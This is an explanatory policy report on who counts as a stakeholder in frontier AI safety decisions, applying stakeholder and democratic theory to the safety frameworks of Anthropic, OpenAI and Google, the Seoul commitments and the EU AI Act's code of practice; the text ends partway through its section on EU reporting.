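# Who counts as a stakeholder in AI safety policy: regulators, academics and the public in the governance of frontier models

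## Who is a stakeholder, and what can a safety policy let a stakeholder do?

A stakeholder is a person or organisation that can affect a decision or is affected by it. In AI safety policy, the decisions are which tests to run on the most capable AI models, what protections to put around them, and whether and when to release them. The companies that build the models make most of these decisions. Governments, university researchers, outside testing organisations, campaign groups, the companies' own employees and the general public also have an interest in the outcome, and policies differ a good deal in which of these groups they give a role in the decisions and how large that role is.

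### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the group by capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so the models that qualify change with every major release. Laws need a more stable definition and often use the amount of computing power used in training. Frontier models are also general-purpose. A model that can draft a letter can usually write software too, and may be able to find weaknesses in other software.

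A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them. Most such policies are based on capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines as levels of performance that trigger specific mitigation measures. These measures, called safeguards, can include a filter that blocks certain requests, protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an outside audit, or a later release date.

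In a framework, which is a private document, a developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Public bodies make that decision in other dangerous industries. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Public regulators published those figures. Developers write their own capability thresholds, mostly in terms of what a model can do, without estimating how likely or how large the harm would be.

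Governments also build on these private texts. OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk in October 2023 at the request of the UK government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety. Narayanan and colleagues analyse that document as a governance proposal, alongside a California bill and a framework from members of the US Congress, and ask who governs under each. In OpenAI's document, the governing parties are OpenAI's own teams, a deployment board that it shared with Microsoft, and outside testers. A proposal from the same year by the civil society organisations Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center covers some of the same technology, but its governing parties include federal agencies, Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and independent auditors with full access to data. It also gives duties to developers.

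The line between voluntary and binding rules can blur further. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. Still, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than legislation does but carry no penalty for organisations that ignore it. They do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance. A company can also change its own policy. In its 2023 document, for example, OpenAI assigned work to a "Superalignment" team that it has since disbanded.

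### Three tests of who counts

The best-known definition comes from business management. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, defined a stakeholder in an organisation as "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" the achievement of its objectives. An earlier definition by the organisation theorist Eric Rhenman used "and" instead of "or", and so excluded people who depended on a firm that did not depend on them. Freeman remarked that replacing Rhenman's "and" with "or" gives something close to his own concept.

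Freeman's reason for including groups that are affected by a firm but cannot affect it was more prudence than justice. He argued that groups with no effect on a firm twenty years earlier could affect it by the 1980s, largely because the firm had ignored what it was doing to them. Managers should therefore attend to an injured group because it may later be able to retaliate. He accepted that some corporations must count terrorist groups as stakeholders, since a sensible firm plans for them, and "legitimacy" in his weak sense means only that a group is worth a manager's time. He put aside the harder question of whether all stakeholders have an equal claim. He also allowed that in practice firms must ignore groups that currently have little or no impact on them, which lets a manager narrow the list to those who can cause trouble now.

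In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed sorting such a list by three attributes. A party has power if it can get the firm to do what it would not otherwise do, legitimacy if its claim seems proper by prevailing social norms, and urgency if its claim is pressing and matters greatly to it. The more of these attributes managers perceive in a party, the more attention they give it. A party with all three is "definitive". One with power and urgency but no legitimacy is "dangerous", and one with legitimacy and urgency but no power is "dependent", because it needs someone else's power to advance its claim.

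This account mainly describes whom managers notice, not whom they ought to notice. Urgency is the weakest of the three attributes for deciding who counts as a stakeholder, because a person's claim is no smaller if they haven't yet heard of the danger.

In democratic theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea back to the Codex of Justinian ("What touches all similarly must be approved by all") and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl applied it to governments, but many of the theorists Fung and Gray survey extend it to companies, philanthropies and other private bodies. The principle applies to a developer's release decision only with that extension.

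The standard objection is that the principle includes almost everyone. Dahl saw the problem himself, and repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should take part in US elections because those elections matter so much to them. Robert Goodin accepted the conclusion in his 2007 article *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. As Fung and Gray summarise it, he held that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. The word "possibly" is hard to avoid because which people a decision affects depends on which option wins, so an electoral roll drawn up in advance must include everyone whom any of the options might affect. For a model that anyone with an internet connection can use, that is roughly the population of the world.

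Defenders of the principle have several replies. One is to give people influence in proportion to their stake. Fung and Gray argue that this is less unusual than it sounds, because a school's parent–teacher association already gives parents and teachers a say that the neighbours do not have. Another is to set a threshold, so that only effects on fundamental interests count. A third is that influence need not mean a vote. A right to speak at a hearing also gives people influence, and so, to a lesser degree, does a rule requiring decision-makers to examine how their choices affect people who are absent. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that an ideal world would let everyone vote but would still limit what could be put to a vote.

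Giving people influence in proportion to their stakes looks the least workable of these for frontier AI, because the developer holds most of the test results needed to measure those stakes. A threshold of severe harm is more workable, since safety frameworks already focus on severe harms. The reply about influence short of a vote is probably the most useful, because many people could be informed or heard about a product launch, even though hardly anyone wants a worldwide vote on it.

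In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes a stricter rival, the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to all and only those who are subject to a decision. This fits governments well because they issue and enforce commands. A company that releases a model commands nobody outside its own staff and customers, so on this view a bystander harmed by the model has no say in its release, though they may have a say in the laws that govern the release.

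### The tests applied to one release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help attackers break into hospital networks. The developer's home government, an independent security researcher, a hospital patient and a foreign state might each claim a part in the decision. The placements below are judgements, and some would change with the details.

| Party | Can affect, or is affected | Power, legitimacy and urgency | All-affected principle |
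|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Both: it can restrict the release, and it answers for hospitals | All three as the release date nears; comes first | Counts only as an agent for the residents at risk |
| Security researcher | Can affect, by finding or publishing a flaw; little personal exposure | Legitimacy, and urgency if the flaw is live; little power | Comes last, with no more at stake than most people |
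| Hospital patient | Affected, with almost no means of affecting | Legitimacy only, until an attack happens; comes last | Comes first, with health or life at stake |
| Foreign state | Both: it can ban the product or misuse it, and has hospitals of its own | Power, perhaps urgency; legitimacy depends on who is judging | Its patients stand level with patients at home |

Freeman's definition includes all four and does not rank them, but the practical advice to ignore groups without impact would exclude the patient first. The patient also ranks last on the attributes that managers notice, having no power and, before an attack, no idea that anything is urgent. But under the all-affected principle, the patient has the strongest claim of anyone.

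By contrast, a principle based on stakes gives the researcher no special place, because knowledge is not a stake, even though she may know more than anybody else about how the model would behave if an attacker used it. (She may also be a patient. Freeman called the several positions that one person can hold a "stakeholder role set".) Policymakers who want to include her for her knowledge have to justify it by what she can contribute. That is a good reason, but it is separate from having a stake, and it doesn't justify including the patient.

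Foreign states are an awkward case because a manager would probably welcome a call from an ally's cyber-defence agency and treat a rival's with suspicion, although patients in both countries face the same danger. Even the home government is really several parties. Freeman warned that "government" is only a category, and that particular agencies and legislatures are what act. A health ministry would want the hospital flaws fixed, while an intelligence service might see a use for them. The fifth party is the criminal gang that plans to use the model. Nobody would invite it to take part, but it can affect the developer's objectives, so it is a stakeholder under Freeman's definition, in the same sense as the terrorists he described.

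### Five roles

A policy can identify its stakeholders without settling what they can do. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in US federal urban programmes, described citizens' power over decisions as a ladder with eight rungs. She did not regard the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism, because people may hear and be heard without any assurance that their views will change the result. Citizens hold a real share of the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

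For frontier AI, it is useful to distinguish five roles a stakeholder can have. A stakeholder may receive information, as when a developer warns hospitals before release that a model is good at finding flaws in the kind of software they run. It may be consulted, which means the developer asks for its views but can disregard them. It may review, which means testing the model or checking the developer's claims against the evidence and reaching its own finding. It may decide, alone or with others, whether to approve the release, block it or attach conditions. Or it may seek a remedy after something goes wrong, through a complaint, a regulator or a court.

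Information and consultation correspond to rungs on Arnstein's ladder, and deciding covers her top three, but review and remedy have no rung of their own. Arnstein was writing about residents who wanted a share of power over programmes in their own neighbourhoods. Residents can see whether the housing got built, but almost nobody outside the developer can see whether a model's safeguards hold, so review requires someone with the access and skill to check. Remedy matters because most of the people a model might harm will have had no part in the decision. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that when public agencies use AI in consequential decisions, the people affected need a clear explanation and a way to challenge the result. The civil society proposal of 2023 likewise included an easy complaint mechanism for users and support for plaintiffs seeking redress. Neither would be simple for the hospital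 patient, who is probably not a user of the model and would have to show that the attackers had used it.

These roles can't be ranked neatly, because a reviewer with full access may find a serious fault but have no power to delay anything, while a patient who was told nothing may still have a case in court. Separating the roles does make the all-affected principle easier to apply, since people with different stakes can have different roles. Everyone at risk could have information and a remedy, and a much smaller group could review or decide.

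### Being named and having influence

A party can appear in a policy without having any effect on it. In the early 1980s, when more women, members of minority groups and academics were becoming outside directors on company boards, Freeman thought it "far from certain" that they were effective and "not merely symbolic". To judge such a seat, we need to know what its holder can see, whether anyone must answer their objections, and who can remove them. Even a regulator with a strong formal role may drift towards the interests of the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture.

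Timing matters as much as any of these. Risk planning is the stage at which an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria. Ziosi and colleagues write that this stage determines which impacts get emphasis and how much risk is acceptable. A party that joins later can dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it is too late to argue that the threshold is in the wrong place.

Stakeholders can also influence a developer without being named in its safety framework. Freeman studied a large company that found one of its unions was a major contributor to a hostile consumer group, which was pressing a government agency to regulate the company more closely. Hospital patients whom no framework names could similarly influence a developer through, say, a patients' association and a legislator. But they would depend on someone else choosing to take up their case, which would make them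 what Mitchell, Agle and Wood called dependent stakeholders.

ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on risk management for AI, has a broad list of stakeholders that can be used to check whom a safety policy names. As Ziosi and colleagues report it, the list covers an organisation's customers, suppliers, partners and other third parties, the people who use the system, regulators, civil society organisations, the communities that the system affects, and society as a whole. The hospital patient fits two of these entries. Academics, the developer's employees and foreign governments have no separate entry, though some of them would fit under broader headings. The standard dates from 2023 and, like most AI risk standards, mainly addresses narrow systems built for one purpose, whose stakeholders are easier to identify. IEEE 7010, a related standard, includes a self-driving car example whose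 stakeholders include pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. With a general-purpose model, it may be unclear what the downstream effects are, let alone who bears them.

Listing stakeholders has not led to much involvement. Ziosi and colleagues find that many risk-management frameworks urge organisations to involve people when scoping an assessment, but that methods for involving affected stakeholders systematically "remain limited or underutilised", despite evidence that such engagement leads to fairer definitions of the problem. They sort the field's unsolved problems by type and class this one as a shortcoming in implementation, rather than a scientific disagreement or a clash with established risk management, meaning there is apparent agreement on what organisations should do but organisations are not doing it.

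## Whom do the companies' safety frameworks name, and what role does each party get?

Frontier developers have made their own, weak promise about involving outsiders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already done, and to be open with outsiders about how it worked.

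Two clauses identify those outsiders. Under the first, companies should be transparent with the public, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate. Under the second, each company should explain "how, if at all", it involves governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether it keeps to that framework.

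The second clause includes the words "if at all", so a company could satisfy it by writing that it involves nobody. Other parts of the commitments give home governments a larger role. Companies should consider the results of government testing and set their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments. Academics, civil society and the public are named only in the "if at all" clause.

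### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes the company's process in the most detail. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers its models pose and its reasons for accepting them. The company's own specialists draft the report and collect comments from colleagues and "usually" from trusted outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board.

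The board and the trust have more power in one situation. Both must approve the Risk Report if a major reason for Anthropic's decision to go ahead is the argument that its models add little to a danger rival models have already created.

Anthropic wants outsiders to have a much larger role across the industry than it gives them itself. In its recommendations for all developers, it writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. At Anthropic, two executives decide whether the arguments are good enough. The company explains that it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone while competitors don't follow them.

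OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's approach to severe risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results for each major release and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision. "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

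The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to meet the baseline requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation", including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers the models that Google DeepMind builds, is the least informative of the three about people. Its governance section is one paragraph long. Before Google externally releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't identify that function, so an outsider can't tell from the framework whether a product committee, a senior executive or the board decides.

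### Eight parties and five roles

The table below sets eight parties against the five roles that a policy can give. A cell has an entry only where a company's current framework gives that kind of party that role, and the quoted words are the evidence for it. Some of the placements required a judgement:

- Unnamed outside experts share a row with evaluators.
- Where a company writes of "governments" or "policymakers" without naming a country, both government rows have an entry.
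- Executives and the staff who run the safety process count as the company itself.
- Information that a company simply publishes counts once, under the public.

| Party | Information | Consultation | Review | Decision | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Anthropic: "share this content with policymakers". OpenAI: "reporting to appropriate authorities". Google: "aim to share relevant information" | OpenAI: "where appropriate, incorporates feedback". Google: "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" | None | None | None |
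| Foreign government | All three, in the same words | OpenAI: "the European Commission and other government agencies". Google: same words as above | None | None | None |
| Academics | None | OpenAI: "feedback from academic researchers" | None | None | None |
| Evaluators and other outside experts | Anthropic: "will be shared with at least one external reviewer" | Anthropic: "usually also seek feedback". OpenAI: "may solicit and obtain input". Google: "as needed" | Anthropic: "will commission a third-party review". OpenAI: "when available and feasible". Google: "as appropriate" | None | None |
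| Civil society | None | None | None | None | None |
| Employees | Anthropic: "at least 200". OpenAI: "request and receive a summary" | Anthropic: "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" | None | None | Anthropic: "promptly investigate". OpenAI: "track and appropriately investigate" |
| Board or trust | Anthropic: "promptly share their decision(s)". OpenAI: "given visibility into processes" | Anthropic: "consult with the Board" | Anthropic: "upon the LTBT's request". OpenAI: "can review decisions". Google: "reviewed by the appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Anthropic: "explicit approval". OpenAI: "may reverse a decision" | None |
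| Public | Anthropic: "publish a public version". OpenAI: "release information" | None | None | None | None |

With eight parties and five roles, each company has 40 possible entries. Anthropic fills 13, OpenAI 13 and Google 7, for a total of 33 out of 120. Another reader might classify two or three entries differently. For example, OpenAI lists user feedback and external reporting forms among the ways it may detect a safety incident. The public has no entry under remedy because OpenAI doesn't promise the user an answer, but these channels could also be read as a complaints procedure.

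Of the 33 entries, 20 belong to parties outside the company, and all 20 are for information, consultation or review. None of the three frameworks gives an outside party the power to make decisions or seek a remedy. Academics have one entry, in OpenAI's framework, and civil society has none. Google's framework refers to "relevant external research" but gives the researchers no role.

The wording also gives companies more discretion in dealing with outsiders than with insiders. Of the 20 entries for outsiders, 12, including all six of Google's, leave the choice to the company with phrases such as "may", "usually", "aim to", "where appropriate" and "when available and feasible". Two other outsider entries cover OpenAI's incident reports to authorities, which it promises to make when the law requires them. The 13 entries for employees, boards and trustees contain no such phrases, except where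 they give the board discretion.

A party with an empty cell may still have a role in practice. Google may well consult academics every week without having written it down, but if it stopped, academics could not point to a sentence in the framework that required the consultation.

Even combined, the three frameworks fill only 16 of the 40 cells. Civil society has no entries, and the public has one, for information.

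### Whose advice OpenAI takes when it identifies risks

The row for academics is based on a list, in both of OpenAI's frameworks, of the sources OpenAI uses to work out which capabilities could cause severe harm. In the 2025 version, OpenAI starts with its own research and then adds, "where appropriate", feedback from academics, outside specialists, the Frontier Model Forum and similar industry groups, and the US government "and its partners", along with legal and policy requirements. The 2026 version is almost identical, except that the government sources are now the US government, the European Commission and other government agencies.

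OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so one of the outside sources on its list consists of OpenAI and its competitors. No source on the list represents people who might be harmed. The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 lists civil society organisations and affected communities, but OpenAI's list includes neither. This matters because OpenAI uses the list when deciding which risks to look for, and a group it never consults, such as a hospital association, can't suggest a risk it has missed.

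The wording of Section 5 of the 2026 framework, "Input from external experts", covers more people. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts "and other stakeholders". It doesn't define "other stakeholders", which could include a patients' group or a customer. The section names two purposes for the input, assessing risk and judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but not deciding where to set the risk tiers. Because the section says "may", OpenAI could comply with it without consulting anyone.

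The two documents also differ in how severe a harm must be to count. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the legal definitions, the risks include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a model contributed materially to an attack on hospital networks that killed 200 patients, the Frontier Governance Framework would cover it, but the deaths would be well below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers harms below that threshold. Anthropic sets no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks,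 so it might not cover the hospital attack.

### When Google would tell a government

Of the three companies, only Google sets out a general test for when it would warn a government about a particular model. The model must have reached a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If the model also poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and telling the appropriate authorities "will facilitate safety of frontier AI", Google will "aim to share relevant information" with them. This may include evaluation results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality and to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information".

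The word "unmitigated" limits when Google would tell a government about a dangerous model. Suppose the model that could help attackers break into hospital networks reaches Google's threshold for cyberattacks. Google adds filters and monitoring, tests them, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google now considers the risk mitigated, so nothing in the framework leads it to tell any government that the model reached the threshold. The health ministry would find out if Google chose to mention it, if a law required Google to do so, or if the filters failed.

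If Google instead judges the safeguards inadequate, its own rules don't allow the external release. The disclosure clause would then apply mainly to models Google is still holding back, or to released models whose safeguards have turned out weaker than it thought. Early warning in these important cases would be useful. But a government that relied on this clause would never see the evidence behind a decision that the safeguards were good enough, which is the decision it would probably most want to check.

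Google also has no entry in the public row. The disclosure section of its framework covers disclosure to government authorities, and Google "may also consider" disclosure to other external organisations. The framework does not commit Google to publishing the results of its risk assessments.

### What Anthropic's employees see and the public does not

Anthropic produces different versions of its Risk Report for different readers. At least 200 employees receive the complete text. Other staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted version, and the public version may leave out more. Reasons for redaction include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction in the public version and aims to explain it briefly.

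The figure of 200 dates from July 2026. Under the previous version, all staff with ordinary clearance were to see the unredacted report. Anthropic explained that some information was both material to its risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter handling, especially as the company grew. The number of people entitled to the complete text therefore probably fell, but the new minimum guaranteed that at least some employees outside the leadership would have it.

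These employees in effect stand in for the public, because they can compare the full report with the public version. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report covers models above a very high capability threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides whether a report meets that description, and Anthropic notes that the many employees who have the full text can object if they think it does. Their understanding of the material makes them useful in this role, but they work for the company and the public didn't choose them.

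Anthropic's policy offers governments little beyond the company's opinions. The firm commitment in the table is to identify the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons, write policy recommendations on detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers. This information about a threat could be valuable, but the commitment doesn't entitle a government to see a Risk Report before the public does. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy isn't a complete account of what governments receive.

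### Who can change the rules

All three companies can rewrite their frameworks without asking anyone outside. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI's lawyers run the process for its Frontier Governance Framework. Material updates go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes within 30 days of making them. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and sends the result to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

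None of the companies promises to publish a draft and invite comments, which is how regulators ordinarily hear from people they hadn't thought of. Outsiders do have some influence after a policy is published. When Anthropic issued a complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that two passages were unclear, including the definition of the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic (2026) changed both in April, though it says neither change altered the substance much. Much earlier, METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, helped to invent this kind of document, and OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies that METR first introduced. No developer now gives METR a role by name in its framework.

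Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much control the company keeps over when its safety rules change. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI defined a "Critical" level of capability that called for safeguards even during development, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, a rewrite of the framework was under way, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model as Critical and still linked to the 2025 framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework in development, which would codify the evidence the company would want before continuing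 a training run.

OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise, and it may have had good reasons to put new safeguards in place before revising the document. But no outsider had a role that would have let them insist that the revision come first. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post about safeguards from training to deployment, the company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The 2025 framework gave the group the task of reviewing every release in scope. The November wording also covers earlier stages of development, so it isn't necessarily a retreat, but it doesn't specify which determinations the group sees.

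The Seoul commitments include three tasks that bear on the role of outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give outsiders some part in the first, assessing the risks of models. None of the three assigns them a part in the second, judging whether the framework is adequate. The third is checking that the company keeps to its framework. Only Anthropic commits to bringing in an outsider for this, roughly once a year, and that review covers procedure but not whether the outcome was safe. OpenAI and Google assess their own adherence.

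### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large American developers published frameworks in 2025 that follow the same pattern. Meta's brings outside experts into threat modelling, which means working out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Amazon's relies partly on outside firms for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. At Microsoft, executives make the final decision on deployment, and employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. xAI's framework provides for notifying law enforcement if the company learns of an imminent threat of serious harm. It also refers to protections for employees who take such a concern to a government agency, a route that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions in the documents discussed above. None of the four frameworks gives an outside party a share in the decision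 to release a model.

The best-known systematic comparison, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. By the paper's calculation, a company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would score 52%.

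The study measures the quality of risk management as companies describe it on paper, not participation. Governance is one of its four parts, and companies can earn credit there for good internal oversight as well as outside scrutiny. The study also came out before the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. But the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in nearly every framework affect outsiders. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, which leaves a patients' group, for example, with no numerical limit to dispute. Most also lacked a systematic way of looking for unknown risks. Finding those risks is arguably where a company would gain most from asking people unlike its own staff.

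### Security, speed and expertise

The companies say the lists are short partly for security reasons. A full account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen, or of how to get around its safeguards, would be useful to an attacker. That risk is real, and it grows as more people read the account. Anthropic cites public safety as a reason for redaction, and Google attaches confidentiality conditions even to what it tells governments.

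However, Anthropic keeps its complete report confidential while sharing it with 200 employees, so it could also share it with a small number of academics or officials who accept the same restrictions. Anthropic also redacts for reasons other than security, including trade secrets. Redacting trade secrets protects the company, and a company might separate this reason from security when it explains what it has left out. Most importantly, security is a reason to limit information, but it has little bearing on consultation about how much risk is acceptable, because people can discuss that without seeing dangerous details.

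The second reason is speed. OpenAI explains in its 2025 framework that it was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up. It also asks its Safety Advisory Group to make recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A company that waits three months for comments on every update will fall behind one that doesn't.

This objection is fair when applied to consulting widely on each release, but weak when applied to consulting on the framework, which OpenAI and Google plan to review about once a year. Anthropic revises its policy more often, with five versions between February and July 2026, but its Risk Reports come out only every three to six months. Informing people can also be quick. OpenAI concluded one night in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it told the public the next day in *Responding to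 the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on the ground that transparency with the public and with security specialists was important. OpenAI has since accepted much larger burdens for safety than a month of public comment on a new framework would impose. Constantin's report put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%, and in November OpenAI wrote that its new requirements were slowing the pace of releases.

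The third reason is expertise, since hardly anyone can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge is a good one. Anthropic wants reviewers who understand how such evaluations can give misleading results, and notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports of this kind. This argument holds for testing and for checking technical claims. It would also support a larger role for academics than they now have, since two of the three companies don't mention them as participants.

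The argument from expertise is much less convincing for the decisions at the end of the process. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits". Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". An engineer can estimate how likely the hospital model is to cause a death, but that skill doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many deaths a better coding assistant is worth. Executives make comparable trade-offs in every industry, but in aviation and nuclear power they do so within limits that a public body has set.

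California's law requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, so a company that writes "will" instead of "may" takes on an obligation it could break. This may be another reason, though none of the frameworks mentions it, why the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, is worded so carefully in its section on outside experts. If so, making frameworks enforceable gives companies an incentive to promise outsiders less.

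## What do laws and testing agreements give governments, and what do they give everyone else?

Legislatures can give people outside the companies the power to make decisions and the right to a remedy, neither of which the companies' own frameworks provide. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier models. Each law requires developers to give a public body information they could otherwise have kept private. The British and American governments have also tested models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

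### What the European Union's AI Office receives

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission says the chapter matters only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

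A company that signs the code must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Within five business days of approving it, the company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office therefore has about a working week to read it before the release.

The company also writes a Model Report, which sets out a particular model's risks and the reasons for accepting them, and is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report by that date and the full one up to 15 business days later. The office may therefore not receive the full case for a model's safety until three weeks after people have started using it.

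Under the chapter, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, and does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval. It only has to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed. This requirement is similar to the "if at all" clause in the Seoul commitments, except that the company must now give its answer to a regulator.

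The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If attackers used the model to shut down a hospital's network, the company would have to tell the AI Office within days. Its report would have to describe the victims, but the code's reporting rules don't require the company to inform them.

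The AI Act itself gives the Commission much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gave 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The Commission is the only outside body in this comparison with an express power to act against a model because of its risks, although it can't require companies to get its approval before a release. Its powers also apply to companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025.

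Businesses that build products on a model can ask for technical documentation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and the Act lets them complain to the AI Office about a breach. Anyone else can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission supervises the models themselves.

### Two documents about the same model

The code also provides for a public version of the Model Report. The table compares what the company must put in each.

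| Subject | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Case for release | Detailed justification, safety margins, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | No separate requirement |
| Test results | All relevant results, how testers obtained and scored them, and at least five random samples from each evaluation | "High-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results |
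| Safeguards | Every safety measure and its limitations, plus the security measures | "High-level descriptions", without details that would weaken them |
| Outside influence | Whether input from outsiders informed the decision, and any available reports by external evaluators | No separate requirement |
| Next six months | Planned development methods, and how later versions may differ | No separate requirement |

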